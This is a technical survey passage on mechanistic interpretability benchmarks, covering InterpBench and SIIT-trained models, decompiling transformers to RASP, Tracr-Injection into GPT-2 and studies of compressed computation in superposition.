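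The strictness loss also partly provides a remedy that Méloux and colleagues suggest, which is to require a causal reason for leaving a component out of an explanation. However, the InterpBench models do badly on their test for circuits, which removes everything outside the circuit, much like zeroing all the non-aligned nodes. Only the emoji model keeps 100% accuracy. The other 15 circuits pass the swap tests but can't reproduce the model's behaviour on their own.

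Some ambiguity remains even with a fixed mapping and perfect scores. In `frac_prevs`, the first MLP could mark every token that is *not* an "x". The head would then average those marks and subtract the result from 1. Every swap would have the same effect as in the compiled model, because the two kinds of mark carry the same information.

Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, prove a general version of this. They consider explanations in which each concept corresponds to a fixed block of variables, just as each step here corresponds to a component. The only changes guaranteed to preserve every such explanation are reversible recodings within a block and rearrangements of the variables with the blocks relabelled to match. For example, if one block holds $p$ and another holds $q$, replacing $p$ with $p$ XOR $q$ mixes the two, so changing $q$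 while $p$ stays the same now requires changing both blocks. A fixed mapping rules out this kind of mixing. The theorem assumes that every variable belongs to some concept, so it doesn't cover non-aligned nodes.

Recoding can move a computation from one component to another. For example, a program might double a number in one MLP and add 1 in the next. A network could instead compute $2x + 1$ in the first MLP and copy the result in the second. In both cases, swapping either MLP gives the source's answer, so SIIT can't distinguish the two implementations. The labels would correctly list both MLPs as part of the circuit, but would put "adds 1" on the wrong one.

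This matters more for some uses of InterpBench than for others. Tan and colleagues, who train a system to locate circuits, need to know only which parts belong to the circuit. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, similarly includes an IOI model trained for 70 hours with SIIT, because scoring a method against a list of known connections is easier than scoring it by how well the circuit it finds imitates the model. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* takes each component's role from the RASP source and compares language models' explanations with it. An explanation that correctly described a recoded component could therefore score lower. Anders and Garriga-Alonso foresaw a similar difficulty with sparse autoencoders, because if one fails to find the expected features in an SIIT model, either the autoencoder or the training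 could be at fault.

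## How closely do these models resemble normally trained ones?

Gupta and colleagues developed SIIT to make models with known circuits more realistic. In 2024 they tested whether it did by comparing SIIT models with models trained normally on the same tasks. They compared the models' weights and how accuracy changes as a circuit-finding method removes parts of each model.

| | Difference from natural weights (KL divergence) | Similarity to natural models under ablation (correlation) |
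| --- | --- | --- |
| Tracr | 6.87 | 0.57 |
| SIIT | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| IIT | 0.12 | 0.86 |

By both measures, SIIT models are much closer to natural ones than Tracr's are. But the KL divergences are for a single matrix from one task, `frac_prevs`, and the correlations are averages over five tasks. Gupta and colleagues also trained new models for these comparisons, so the figures don't directly describe the released InterpBench models. The new models have the same number of heads and MLPs as the compiled ones, without the released models' spare heads.

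### The weight histograms

The weights come from the output matrix of the first MLP, which computes `is_x` in the compiled model. Gupta and colleagues shifted each model's weights so that they averaged zero, and made a histogram of them. The KL divergence between two histograms is

$$D(P \,\Vert\, Q) = \sum_i P_i \ln \frac{P_i}{Q_i},$$

where $P_i$ and $Q_i$ are the shares of the two models' weights that fall into bin $i$. It is 0 when the histograms are identical, and large when one model has many weights in a bin where the other has few.

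This explains why Tracr does so badly. The compiled MLP writes only to the `is_x` dimension, so with a 14-dimensional residual stream at least 13 of every 14 weights in the matrix are zero. If the bin around zero holds 93% of the compiled weights and 5% of the natural ones, then with the compiled weights as $P$, that bin alone contributes 0.93 × ln(0.93/0.05), or about 2.7. The histograms of the SIIT, IIT and natural models, by contrast, look the same to the eye.

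However, a histogram doesn't show where the weights are. If you shuffled the entries of the natural model's matrix, the KL divergence from the original would be exactly 0, but the MLP would no longer work. Conversely, rotating the compiled model's residual stream would leave its algorithm unchanged but spread each nonzero weight in this matrix over a whole row, which would probably make the histogram look more natural.

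It's also hard to say how good a divergence of 0.16 is. SIIT, IIT and natural models all start from random weights and learn by gradient descent, so their weights may look alike partly because they started out alike. Gupta and colleagues don't report results for an untrained network or a second natural model with a different random seed, both of which would be useful controls. The nearest thing to a reference point is the divergence of 0.04 between the SIIT and IIT models.

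Later papers state the claim more broadly than this evidence supports. Tan and colleagues write that SIIT gives parameter distributions closer to those of conventionally trained models, and *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* states that SIIT models have weight distributions that match trained ones. These broader claims may well be true, but the published figures cover only one matrix.

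### Behaviour under ablation

The second measure uses ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), a circuit-finding method from 2023 that works backwards from a network's output. It scores each connection by intervening on it and removes those that score below a threshold. As the threshold rises, ACDC goes from keeping most of the network to removing most of it.

Gupta and colleagues ran ACDC on each model at a range of thresholds. At each one, they replaced the nodes ACDC had rejected with their average activations and measured the model's accuracy. This gave each model a curve of accuracy against threshold. They then calculated how strongly the natural model's curve correlates with those of the Tracr, SIIT and IIT models for the same task.

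This is a better test than the histogram because it depends on what the components do. SIIT models also correlate more strongly with natural models (0.80) than with the compiled models they were trained to imitate (0.64). In a larger set of 11 randomly chosen tasks, SIIT models again correlated consistently more strongly with natural models than Tracr models did.

A correlation doesn't show whether two models are equally accurate, though. Suppose a natural model's accuracy at four thresholds is 100%, 90%, 60% and 20%, and another model's is 60%, 55%, 40% and 20%. The correlation is 1, even though the models differ by 40 percentage points at the first threshold. Gupta and colleagues partly address this by plotting the average accuracy across thresholds for all 16 main tasks, where SIIT and natural models again look the most similar. Removing more of a network also usually makes it less accurate,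 so some correlation is expected between any two models, and the gap between 0.57 and 0.80 is more informative than the 0.80 itself.

As with the histograms, this test doesn't compare two natural models with each other. This matters because natural models of the same task can differ a lot internally. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* trained ten transformers to find the most frequent character in a string, changing only the random seed. After pruning, the models had seven different computation graphs. A correlation of only about 0.8 between two natural models would mean that SIIT models are already as realistic as this test can show, while 0.95 would mean that there is still a clear difference.

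IIT models score slightly better than SIIT models on both measures. Gupta and colleagues think this is probably because IIT, like ordinary training, leaves the non-aligned nodes unconstrained. If so, the constraint that makes the circuit trustworthy also makes the model less realistic. But they consider the differences too small to support substantial claims, which seems right given only one matrix and five tasks.

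### Where do linearly compressed models stand?

Nobody appears to have published either measure for a linearly compressed Tracr model. Gupta and colleagues compare only Tracr, IIT, SIIT and natural models. So there is no direct evidence that SIIT models are more realistic than compressed ones, although it seems likely.

For `frac_prevs`, the result of a histogram test would depend on which matrix is tested. Compression would fill in many of the zeros in the first MLP's output matrix, so its histogram would probably look more like a normally trained model's. The second MLP is idle and its weights would all still be zero, so its histogram would not improve. Under ablation, a compressed model would probably behave much like the compiled one, because removing an idle component would still not reduce performance.

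### A comparison with language models

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make a more indirect comparison in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, but they do use released InterpBench models. They studied ten of them, along with four tasks for which researchers had already described circuits in pretrained language models. For each task, they made alternative circuits of equal size by replacing parts of the known circuit with other components. They then checked how often the worse of two alternatives got the better result on a standard score. The score measures how closely a circuit's output probabilities match the full model's when activations from other inputs replace everything outside the circuit. The worse circuit is the one that matches the full model's answer less often on new inputs.

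The score favoured the worse circuit in 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs for the language models and in 0.7% to 16.3% for the InterpBench models. Eight of the ten InterpBench models had rates below the lowest language-model rate, so most of them are easier cases for this score than the language models. The 16.3% rate comes from a model that normalises how often each token occurs. It's unclear whether SIIT contributes to the difference, because the tasks and model sizes also differ.

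### Small gradients

When Gupta and colleagues inspected their SIIT models by hand, they also noticed that the gradients were very small. They suggest this may come from training until both IIA and SIIA reach 100%. They give no figures and don't compare the gradients with those of natural models, so any difference has yet to be measured.

The explanation is plausible for tasks with categorical outputs. With the cross-entropy loss, the gradient for the right option's score is $p - 1$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that option. If $p$ is 99.99%, the gradient is -0.0001. A language model that gives the correct next word a probability of 60% has a gradient of -0.4, which is 4,000 times as large. But a natural model trained to near certainty on the same easy task would also have tiny gradients, so the cause may be the task and the length of training rather than the swaps.

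Small gradients matter because some circuit-finding methods use gradients to estimate the effect of changing a component's activation. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change. In a very confident model, that effect may be almost zero even when swapping the whole activation would reverse the answer, so an important component can look unimportant.

This also complicates Gupta and colleagues' defence of InterpBench as a worst-case analysis. They argue that a method that can't find the right circuit in such small models won't give faithful results on the largest language models. That is reasonable when a method fails because the circuit is difficult, but it doesn't follow when a gradient-based method fails because the model is too confident, since language models are usually much less certain about the next word.

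### Size, tasks and features

Gupta and colleagues describe their models as "realistic for their size", but the models are very small. The largest they describe, the IOI model, has half as many layers as GPT-2 small, a third as many heads per layer and a twelfth of the width. Training is slow even at this size, and *MIB*'s IOI model took 70 hours.

Width alone doesn't seem to be what keeps SIIT models from resembling normally trained ones. The SIIT models in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* are up to 2,048 dimensions wide, and all 600 were at least 96% accurate. But their only task was to check whether ten numbers are a permutation of the numbers from 1 to 10, and the paper says that much of what the larger models contain may not contribute to the algorithm. Making a network wider doesn't make it more like a language model if its task stays the same.

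Each InterpBench model performs a single task, whereas predicting the next word involves many. A model for `frac_prevs` has to represent little more than which tokens are "x", which positions to average over and the resulting fraction, so it doesn't need to pack thousands of features into overlapping directions. Gupta and colleagues didn't use their models to study superposition or test sparse autoencoders because they thought the models had too few features for the results to mean much.

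A natural model trained only on `frac_prevs` has the same limitation. Both 2024 measures use such models as their standard, so even a perfect score would only mean that an SIIT model resembles another tiny single-task transformer. SIIT narrows the gap between compiled models and small trained ones, but we can learn very little from these measures about how closely small trained models resemble language models.

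### Do natural models run RASP-like programs?

Natural-looking weights would be less useful if trained transformers never computed anything like a RASP program. InterpBench would then contain realistic networks running unrealistic algorithms. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) provides the best evidence on this so far, because it starts with ordinarily trained transformers and tries to extract a program from each. The method has three steps:

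1. Rewrite the transformer as a program in D-RASP, a dialect of RASP. Each path that information can take through the network becomes a separate variable. The translation is exact if the model's layer normalisation can be replaced with a linear operation.
2. Remove every part of the program that isn't needed to reproduce the model's outputs. Gradient descent learns which parts to keep and which constants should replace the rest.
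3. Replace the remaining matrices and MLPs with simple, readable operations from a library, such as "select the matching token", wherever this preserves the outputs.

The first step works for any transformer that meets the condition, so it doesn't show whether a model is RASP-like. The test is whether the resulting program can then be made short. For the task of finding the most frequent character, a one-layer model became a 56-line program and a four-layer model became a 16,201,616-line one. Pruning reduced both to the same three lines, which count the characters and output the most common one.

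The researchers counted a decompilation as successful if the program matched the model's predictions on at least 90% of inputs. They trained small GPT-2-style transformers, with one to four layers, on inputs of up to 50 tokens. They tested the models on inputs of up to 150 tokens because earlier theory had linked generalisation to longer inputs with the existence of a short RASP program.

| Type of task | Works on longer inputs? | Tasks | Decompiled |
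| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Algorithmic, such as sorting or copying | yes | 8 | 8 |
| Algorithmic | no | 3 | 0 |
| Formal language, such as balanced brackets | yes | 14 | 9 |
| Formal language | no | 3 | 0 |

The method succeeded on 17 of 28 tasks, all of them among the 22 where the model worked on longer inputs. The conditions were favourable, since the researchers trained models with up to 108 combinations of settings for each task and chose the one that generalised best. When they retrained one architecture for each of the eight successful algorithmic tasks with ten random seeds, they could decompile 56 of the 80 models. They could decompile all ten models for sorting, but only one of the ten for a counting task.

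### What the extracted programs look like

One of the programs closely resembles `frac_prevs`. The task is to read a string of brackets, nested at most four deep, and list which symbols may come next. The trained model attends equally to all positions so far and computes what fraction of them are opening brackets, closing brackets and the bos token. An MLP then compares the fractions. Since bos occurs exactly once, its fraction is the share of a single token. After "bos ( ( )", for example, the fractions are 1/4 for bos, 2/4 for opening brackets and 1/4 for closing ones. The difference between opening and closing brackets is 1/4, the same as the bos fraction, so one bracket is still open. The model lists an opening bracket if fewer than four are open, a closing bracket if at least one is open, and the end of the string if none are.

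Weiss and colleagues had written a bracket checker in RASP that works in much the same way, so here training found roughly what a programmer would write. But the models for nesting depths of 2 and 12 gave opening and closing brackets different amounts of attention and needed a more complicated calculation afterwards. The model for depth 3 couldn't be decompiled, although it was 100% accurate at every length.

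The sorting program is short, but unlike Lindner and colleagues' `sort_unique`, it doesn't count smaller tokens. The trained model writes the sorted list one number at a time, and at each step it attends most to the smallest number that is larger than the last one it wrote. If the input is "10 15 4 9" and it has just written 9, it attends mostly to 10. An MLP then picks the number with the most attention. When no larger number is left, the attention spreads out and the MLP ends the list. Part of the difference comes from the task, since `sort_unique` produces all its outputs at once. Still, a normally trained model can run a RASP-like program different from the one a researcher would have compiled.

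The extracted programs are also less tidy than handwritten ones. The library's simple operations could replace only 34% of the attention-selection steps, 30% of the steps that produce the output and 19% of the MLPs. Researchers have to interpret the rest by looking at tables of learned numbers or at how an MLP responds to sample inputs.

### When decompilation fails

Most failures occurred because the method couldn't replace layer normalisation with a linear operation. This happened with five formal-language models that were perfectly accurate at all tested lengths. According to the paper, the method can miss a short program in such cases, so these failures don't prove that the models had none. For one of the five languages, however, theory predicts that no program exists in C-RASP, a closely related dialect.

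Accuracy on the training lengths was a poor guide to whether a model could be decompiled. Partway through training, a model that copies strings was 99.9% accurate on inputs of up to 50 tokens but 81% accurate on the longest ones, and it couldn't be decompiled, though the finished model could. The researchers also took six models that were at least 99.4% accurate on the training lengths but did badly on the longest inputs, and tried to match their predictions on the training lengths only. This worked for three models, but for the other three the simplified models' predictions almost never matched the originals'. A model can therefore be almost perfectly accurate on the training lengths even when this method can't find a short program for it.

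This matters for InterpBench because its natural models only have to do well on inputs like those they were trained on. Some of them may not follow anything like the RASP program for their task. If so, an SIIT model could have weights very similar to the natural model's but use a quite different algorithm. Decompiling both models and comparing the programs would test this more directly than a histogram or an ablation curve.

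The 2026 work doesn't extend to language models. The researchers think a whole language model probably couldn't be reduced to a short RASP program, because its training text is too varied, but they think it might contain short programs for particular tasks. Their main evidence for this is the induction head, a mechanism in language models that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. Their decompiled program for copying strings that have no repeated tokens does the same thing.

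## Can a known program share a network with other tasks?

A language model uses the same heads and MLPs for arithmetic, grammar and recalling facts. Researchers think this sharing is one cause of polysemantic neurons, since a neuron used for several tasks may respond to something different in each. Each model in InterpBench performs only one task, so there is little pressure on it to develop such neurons.

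### How much do trained networks share?

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) measured how much the circuits for different tasks overlap, using five language models and six tasks, including addition, IOI and science questions. For each example, they scored all heads and MLPs by their estimated effect on the answer and kept the top 10%. A task's circuit was the set of components kept in at least half of the examples. They then zeroed whole circuits and measured the loss of accuracy.

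With one scoring method, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. With a second method, the difference was 5.4 points. In Llama-3.2-3B, the six circuits shared 17 components under the first method, 14 of them MLPs. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) found even more sharing, with every MLP in every circuit it studied.

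Some of this overlap may come from the scoring method. The circuits that the first method found for two different tasks overlapped by 56% on average, but the circuits that the two methods found for the same task overlapped by only 23%. Tasks also share individual neurons far less than whole MLPs. When Li and Subramani built circuits from neurons, removing a task's own circuit reduced performance by 27 to 29 points more than removing another task's. So two tasks can depend on the same MLP while using mostly different neurons inside it.

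A shared component may also do different things in different tasks. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, gave models prompts stating which connections exist between three points, then asked about one of the connections. When they added a vector to the activations in an early layer of Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B, the models answered about a different connection, although the written question hadn't changed. The same heads began responding to the new fact. A label for such a head would have to include the task it applies to.

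### Several circuits through the same MLPs

In 2024, Anders and Garriga-Alonso tried to build small transformers in which several known circuits share MLPs. They designed circuits for four tasks by hand:

- **Balanced brackets:** Count each opening bracket as +1 and each closing bracket as -1. The string is balanced if the running total never falls below zero and ends at zero.
- **More opening brackets:** Decide whether a string has more opening than closing brackets.
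- **Consecutive duplicates:** Replace repeats with a padding token, so that "a a b c c a" becomes "a PAD b c PAD a".
- **Unique tokens:** Replace every token that has already appeared, so that "a a b c c a" becomes "a PAD b c PAD PAD".

They chose tasks with a categorical output at every position because language models work this way too. This ruled out `frac_prevs`, whose outputs are fractions. They first trained each circuit into its own transformer with their revised version of SIIT, to check that it used only operations a transformer can perform. Anders released these models in August 2024 in *polysemantic-benchmarks*, a Hugging Face repository. The networks are tiny. The unique-token model's file is 161 kB, enough for about 40,000 weights at four bytes each.

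To combine tasks, Anders and Garriga-Alonso merged the tasks' datasets, put a token at the start of each input to identify the task, and padded shorter inputs so that all had the same length. If one task has 10 tokens per input and another has 15, the second contributes 60% of the terms in a loss calculated per token. For now, they avoided this imbalance by using a length of 15 for every task.

They also needed a single high-level model for the combination. It runs all the circuits on every input and treats the steps assigned to the same MLP as one node. Swapping an MLP's activation therefore swaps the intermediate results of all the circuits that use it. The high-level model then outputs the answer from the circuit that matches the task token. Each circuit has its own attention heads, and one more head is assigned to read the task token.

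### When a swap changes the task

Swapping the output of the head that reads the task token can leave an input with tokens that make no sense. The transformer sees each token as a number, and different tasks reuse the same numbers:

| Token number | Bracket task | Letter task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | ( | a |
| 3 | ) | b |
| 4 | none | c |

Suppose the base is the letter sequence "a b c", encoded as tokens 2, 3, 4, and the source is a bracket string. After the swap, the high-level model has to treat those tokens as brackets. Tokens 2 and 3 become "( )", but token 4 has no meaning in the bracket task.

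Anders and Garriga-Alonso considered three solutions. Swapping only between inputs from the same task would leave the head that reads the task token untrained. Combining only tasks with vocabularies of the same size would limit which circuits could share a model. They chose the third, which was to replace any undefined token with a random one from the task's vocabulary, so the "c" becomes either an opening or closing bracket.

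This may make some swaps impossible to get right. If only the high-level model receives the replacement, the transformer has no information about which bracket was chosen. Yet that choice determines whether "( )" followed by a random bracket contains more opening than closing brackets. A transformer with exactly the right circuit could therefore score below 100% on swaps of the task token.

Anders and Garriga-Alonso list the trained models' accuracies in an appendix. They measured accuracy on 2,000 examples per circuit, or 4,000 for a model with two circuits. The examples came from the validation set they also used to decide whether training could stop early, so the scores aren't an independent test. The scores also measure only the models' answers, not the behavior of individual neurons.

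### Did the neurons become polysemantic?

We don't yet know whether a known program can share a network with other tasks, because Anders and Garriga-Alonso ran out of time to check. Setting up and training the models took most of the summer, and Anders was about to start a new job.

Their method doesn't guarantee polysemantic neurons. If two circuits share an MLP with 100 neurons, each could end up using a separate set of 50. SIIT wouldn't detect this, because it swaps the whole MLP at once. Anders and Garriga-Alonso could have forced the circuits to use the same neurons, but they wanted the sharing to arise from gradient descent. They note that superposition would require either many circuits in one model or a very narrow residual stream.

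The task token also makes sharing easier than it is in a language model. Each input has only one task, so a neuron could help count brackets on one input and detect repeated letters on the next without the two tasks interfering. A language model often handles several things at the same token, such as the grammar of a sentence and the facts it mentions.

Even if the neurons were polysemantic, this wouldn't prove that the model uses superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes other causes of polysemanticity, including features that the network represents nonlinearly.

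Anders and Garriga-Alonso planned to test sparse autoencoders on these models next. But if an autoencoder trained on a shared MLP found no feature for the running total of brackets, either the autoencoder or the SIIT training could be at fault. They don't say how to tell which.

Swapping activations can answer part of this question. If swapping the MLP's activation always changes the answer as the high-level model predicts, the MLP must pass on the information that later steps need. But it might encode the running total differently from how the researcher expects, for example as one feature for "zero" and another for "below zero". In that case, the autoencoder and the training would both have worked, and only the researcher's list of expected features would be wrong.

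### Training a program into GPT-2

Instead of combining several small circuits, researchers can add a known program to a network that already does many things. Lindner and colleagues expected that nobody would ever compile a full language model. With Tracr-Injection, Vergara-Browne and Soto instead train a compiled program's variables into an existing one, GPT-2-large. They minimise the sum of three losses:

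$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + L_{\text{ALG}} + L_{\text{KL}}$$

$L_{\text{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy on the task's answers, and $L_{\text{KL}}$ penalises changes to GPT-2's predictions on ordinary web text. $L_{\text{ALG}}$ brings in the program:

$$L_{\text{ALG}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=0}^{k}\Big(1 - \cos\big(h^i_{\text{mapped}},\ h^i_{\text{compiled}}\big)\Big)$$

Here $k$ is the number of layers in the compiled model and $h^i_{\text{compiled}}$ is its residual stream after layer $i$. A learned linear map translates GPT-2's stream after the same layer into the compiled model's dimensions, which gives $h^i_{\text{mapped}}$. The loss is zero when the two vectors point in the same direction after every layer.

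Vergara-Browne and Soto also change the stream during training. After layer $k$, they split it into the part in the program's subspace (the directions the linear map reads) and the part orthogonal to it. They keep the first part and replace the second with that of another example in the batch. For instance, if the stream had two dimensions and the program used only the first, a stream of (3, 5) might receive the second coordinate of (1, 9) and continue as (3, 9). GPT-2 still has to give the original example's answer, so its later layers must rely on what the program's subspace contains.

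This is similar to SIIT's strictness loss, which also requires the answer to stay the same when everything that isn't supposed to affect it is swapped. However, Tracr-Injection has no equivalent of the IIT loss. Its training never swaps one of the program's variables and checks that the answer changes as it would in the compiled model.

The training inputs were short: up to 40 letters for the counting program, integers up to 450 for addition, and up to 30 brackets of three types for the bracket program. Only the balance of each type matters, so "[(])" is correct even though the pairs cross. Vergara-Browne and Soto trained a separate copy of GPT-2 for each program, using a single random seed throughout. Training took about ten hours on one graphics card.

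The original GPT-2 got almost none of the answers right. Fine-tuning added the new skills with little change to its other abilities. Accuracy stayed at about 59% on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word. Perplexity on Shakespeare, a measure of prediction error, rose from 569.7 to at most 572.4. Accuracy at judging the sentiment of film reviews changed more, rising from 67.4% to 75.2% in the bracket model and falling to 64.0% in the counting model. GPT-2 can therefore take on a program's variables without losing much else. The experiment doesn't show whether it could hold two programs at once.

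### Reading the variables

To read a variable from the fine-tuned model, Vergara-Browne and Soto translate the stream with the linear map and take the value whose one-hot dimension is largest. For the prompt "Are parentheses here correctly matched? [(]). Answer:", they recover these values at the brackets:

| | [ | ( | ] | ) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Round brackets: opened minus closed | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
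| Square brackets: opened minus closed | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Is any type unbalanced? | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Balanced so far? | no | no | no | yes |

All of these values are correct, and the answer variable is decoded as "true" at the final colon. But even this example contains a decoding error. The token position variable counts from 0 to 13, then is 16 instead of 14 at the colon.

Vergara-Browne and Soto don't report how often each variable is decoded correctly over a whole test set. They also don't fit a linear map to the ordinary fine-tuned GPT-2. That comparison would be useful because a model that learns to check brackets may well keep a count of each type anyway.

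A model also doesn't have to use a variable that can be read from its stream. The bracket model could write the two differences into the stream, where the linear map finds them, but calculate the answer separately, from the original tokens. If it also wrote this answer into the program's subspace, the later layers would have the inputs they require and all three losses could still be low. The noise experiment with the bracket model can't rule this out, because it disturbed only the directions that held the answer, and damaging a stored answer makes the output worse however the model calculated it.

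### Does the model succeed where the program would?

If GPT-2 had learned the compiled program, it should succeed on the unfamiliar inputs that the program can handle. Only the bracket model did, and its score of 96.6% is weaker evidence of learning the program than it looks. Every string in that test lacks only its last bracket, so a model could get them all right by rejecting any string with an odd number of brackets.

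Vergara-Browne and Soto also tested inputs that the compiled programs can't handle, either because they are too long or because they contain something the program wasn't written for:

| Unfamiliar input | With the compiled model | Ordinary fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brackets: three times as long | 98.5% | 88.6% |
| Brackets: a fourth type, "<>" | 99.1% | 84.3% |
| Addition: four-digit numbers | 0.9% | 6.6% |
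| Addition: decimals | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Counting: three times as long | 2.8% | 3.5% |

They expected the models to generalise to some extent where the compiled program works and not elsewhere, but the results depend on the task. The bracket model does well in all three of its tests, including two that the compiled program fails. The counting model does badly in all three of its tests, even though the program would solve two of them perfectly.

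The bracket results show that training with the program can help a model generalise, but not that the model runs the program, because the compiled version doesn't recognise "<>". GPT-2 may have used the program's variables as a guide to learn a more general way of matching brackets. That would be useful in practice, but it would make the RASP source a less accurate description of the model.

### How much is known about the mechanism?

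Researchers know much less about an SIIT or Tracr-Injection model than about a compiled one, where the compiler determines what every weight does on every valid input. For an SIIT model, they know which head or MLP carries out each step, and they have checked this by swapping activations on inputs from the task. For a Tracr-Injection model, they know which variables they can read at which layers, but not which heads and MLPs compute those variables, or whether the later variables depend on the earlier ones as they do in the program.

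Vergara-Browne and Soto suggest using their models as a ground truth for testing methods that find circuits. The models aren't ready for this, because such methods return components and connections, and Tracr-Injection doesn't provide a correct list of either to compare against. They are better suited to testing methods that find features, such as sparse autoencoders. Researchers could check whether an autoencoder finds the directions for the bracket counts among everything else that GPT-2 represents. The SIIT models with shared MLPs lack that mixture of features.

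In an interchange intervention, a researcher could take the count of square brackets from one input and put it into the stream for another, at a layer where the model has computed the counts but not yet the answer. If the answer changed as it does in the compiled program, the model would be using the count and not just storing it.

Work from 2026 avoids the uncertainty by writing the mechanism directly into the language model. Sah does this with exact circuits, and in *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026), an AI agent writes new capabilities into a model's weights. Researchers know how Sah's circuits work because they designed them. But fewer than 0.06% of the weights in these circuits are nonzero, so the known part of the network still looks compiled, even though the network around it was trained.

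## Can the computation itself be put into superposition?

Tracr's linear compression lets stored features share directions in the residual stream, but every MLP keeps its original neurons. Computing in superposition would also reduce the number of neurons needed, because several functions would share the same ones. SIIT models with several circuits might compute in superposition, but nobody has checked.

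### How functions can share a ReLU

Suppose a network has to output ReLU($p$) and ReLU($q$), and each input is nonzero in only 1% of examples. The obvious solution uses one unit for each function, but a shared unit could compute ReLU($p + q$). When $p$ is 0.6 and $q$ is 0, the shared unit gives 0.6, which is the right value for the first function. Both inputs are nonzero in only about one example in 10,000. But the unit also gives 0.6 when $q$ is 0.6 and $p$ is 0, so later layers can't use the value to distinguish the two cases.

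The solution is to give each function its own combination of several units. Four units, A to D, form six pairs, so they can serve six functions. Each unit adds up the inputs of the functions that use it and applies a ReLU, and each function's output is the average of its two units. The table shows the case where only the function with units A and B is active, with an input of 1.

| Function's units | Values of the units | Output | Correct output |
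| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A and C, A and D, B and C, or B and D | one is 1, the other 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| C and D | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

The active function's output is correct, but four others output 1/2 instead of 0. This interference shrinks if each function uses more units and any two functions share few of them. With five units per function and at most one shared between any two, the wrong outputs would be at most 1/5.

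### The compressed computation dispute

It's easy to design such a network by hand, but harder to show that training produces one. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) seemed to have an example in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. To test a method that splits a network's weights into separate mechanisms, they wanted a network with more mechanisms than neurons.

The network takes 100 inputs between -1 and 1, most of which are zero at any time. A fixed random matrix $W_E$ embeds them in a residual stream with 1,000 dimensions. One MLP with 50 ReLU neurons reads the stream and adds to it, and the transpose of $W_E$ then maps the stream to 100 outputs. The target for each output is $x_i + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$. The stream already carries $x_i$, so the MLP has to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons.

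A naive solution computes 50 of the functions perfectly and ignores the rest. An ignored function adds no error when its input is negative and an average squared error of 1/3 when it is positive, which averages to 1/6. Across all 100 functions, the loss per active input is therefore 0.0833. The trained network reached about 0.06 and treated all 100 inputs similarly. Braun and his co-authors suspected that its solution depended less on sparse inputs than computation in superposition should, so they called it "compressed computation" instead.

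Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, which they first presented at a workshop in 2025, traced the advantage to the residual stream. A hundred random directions in 1,000 dimensions are only nearly orthogonal, so each input leaks slightly into the other outputs. The typical leak is about 0.03. The MLP has to correct for this as well, which means that its real target is

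$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + Mx, \qquad M = I - W_E^T W_E.$$

One would expect the extra term to make the task harder, but it makes it easier. With 50 neurons, the MLP can pass on at most 50 independent directions of its input. If $M$ is zero, all directions matter equally and the network loses the same amount whichever it drops. $M$ strengthens some directions and weakens others, so the network can keep the strong ones. This is probably the main reason for the advantage, since the trained neurons do read from and write to the 50 directions that $M$ favours. Bhagat and his co-authors didn't fully work out the mechanism, but they report several tests that point to $M$:

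- When they trained the network with $M$ set to zero, it did no better than the naive solution on sparse inputs.
- As they increased the entries of a random $M$ to a typical size of about 0.03, the loss fell. Beyond that, it rose again.
- When they took a network trained with $M$ and continued its training without $M$, the loss immediately went back to the naive level.
- Weights that they calculated from $M$ alone, by factorising it, also beat the naive solution, though not by as much as the trained network.

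The third test is especially useful because it rules out the possibility that $M$ only helps training find a good solution that then works without $M$.

### A different loss

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, got a different result by using a loss that gives large errors more weight. They removed the residual connection, so that $M$ is zero, and trained the network to minimise the average fourth power of the error instead of the average square. Heimersheim was also an author of both earlier papers.

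Suppose one solution has errors of 0 and 1 on two functions, and another has an error of 0.7 on both. Their average squared errors are 0.50 and 0.49, so the usual loss barely distinguishes them. Their average fourth-power errors are 0.50 and 0.24, so a fourth-power loss strongly favours spreading the error evenly, which a network can only do here by sharing neurons.

With the squared loss, the network still learned half the functions and ignored the rest, but with a fourth-power loss it learned all 100 about equally well. Exponents of 2.5, 3, 6 and 8 led to the same kind of solution as the fourth power.

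The trained network works much like the example with four units. Each function has a codeword, a set of five to seven neurons that its input activates, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. The weights from an input to the neurons in its codeword average 0.34, and those to the other neurons average -0.02. The output weights roughly invert the input weights. To test this account, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved the activations that one input produces onto the neurons of another input's codeword. Whenever the two codewords were the same length, the largest output was then the one for the new codeword.

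They also built networks by hand from codewords they designed. Apart from the codewords, these networks have only three adjustable numbers: the weight for neurons in the codeword, the weight for all other neurons, and the overall scale of the output.

| Network | Fourth-power loss, relative to the trained network |
| --- | --- |
| Trained | 1 |
| Hand-designed, codewords chosen to overlap little | 1.12 |
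| Hand-designed, random codewords | 1.90 |
| 50 functions exact, constant offset for the rest | about 26 |
| 50 functions exact, the rest ignored | about 28 |

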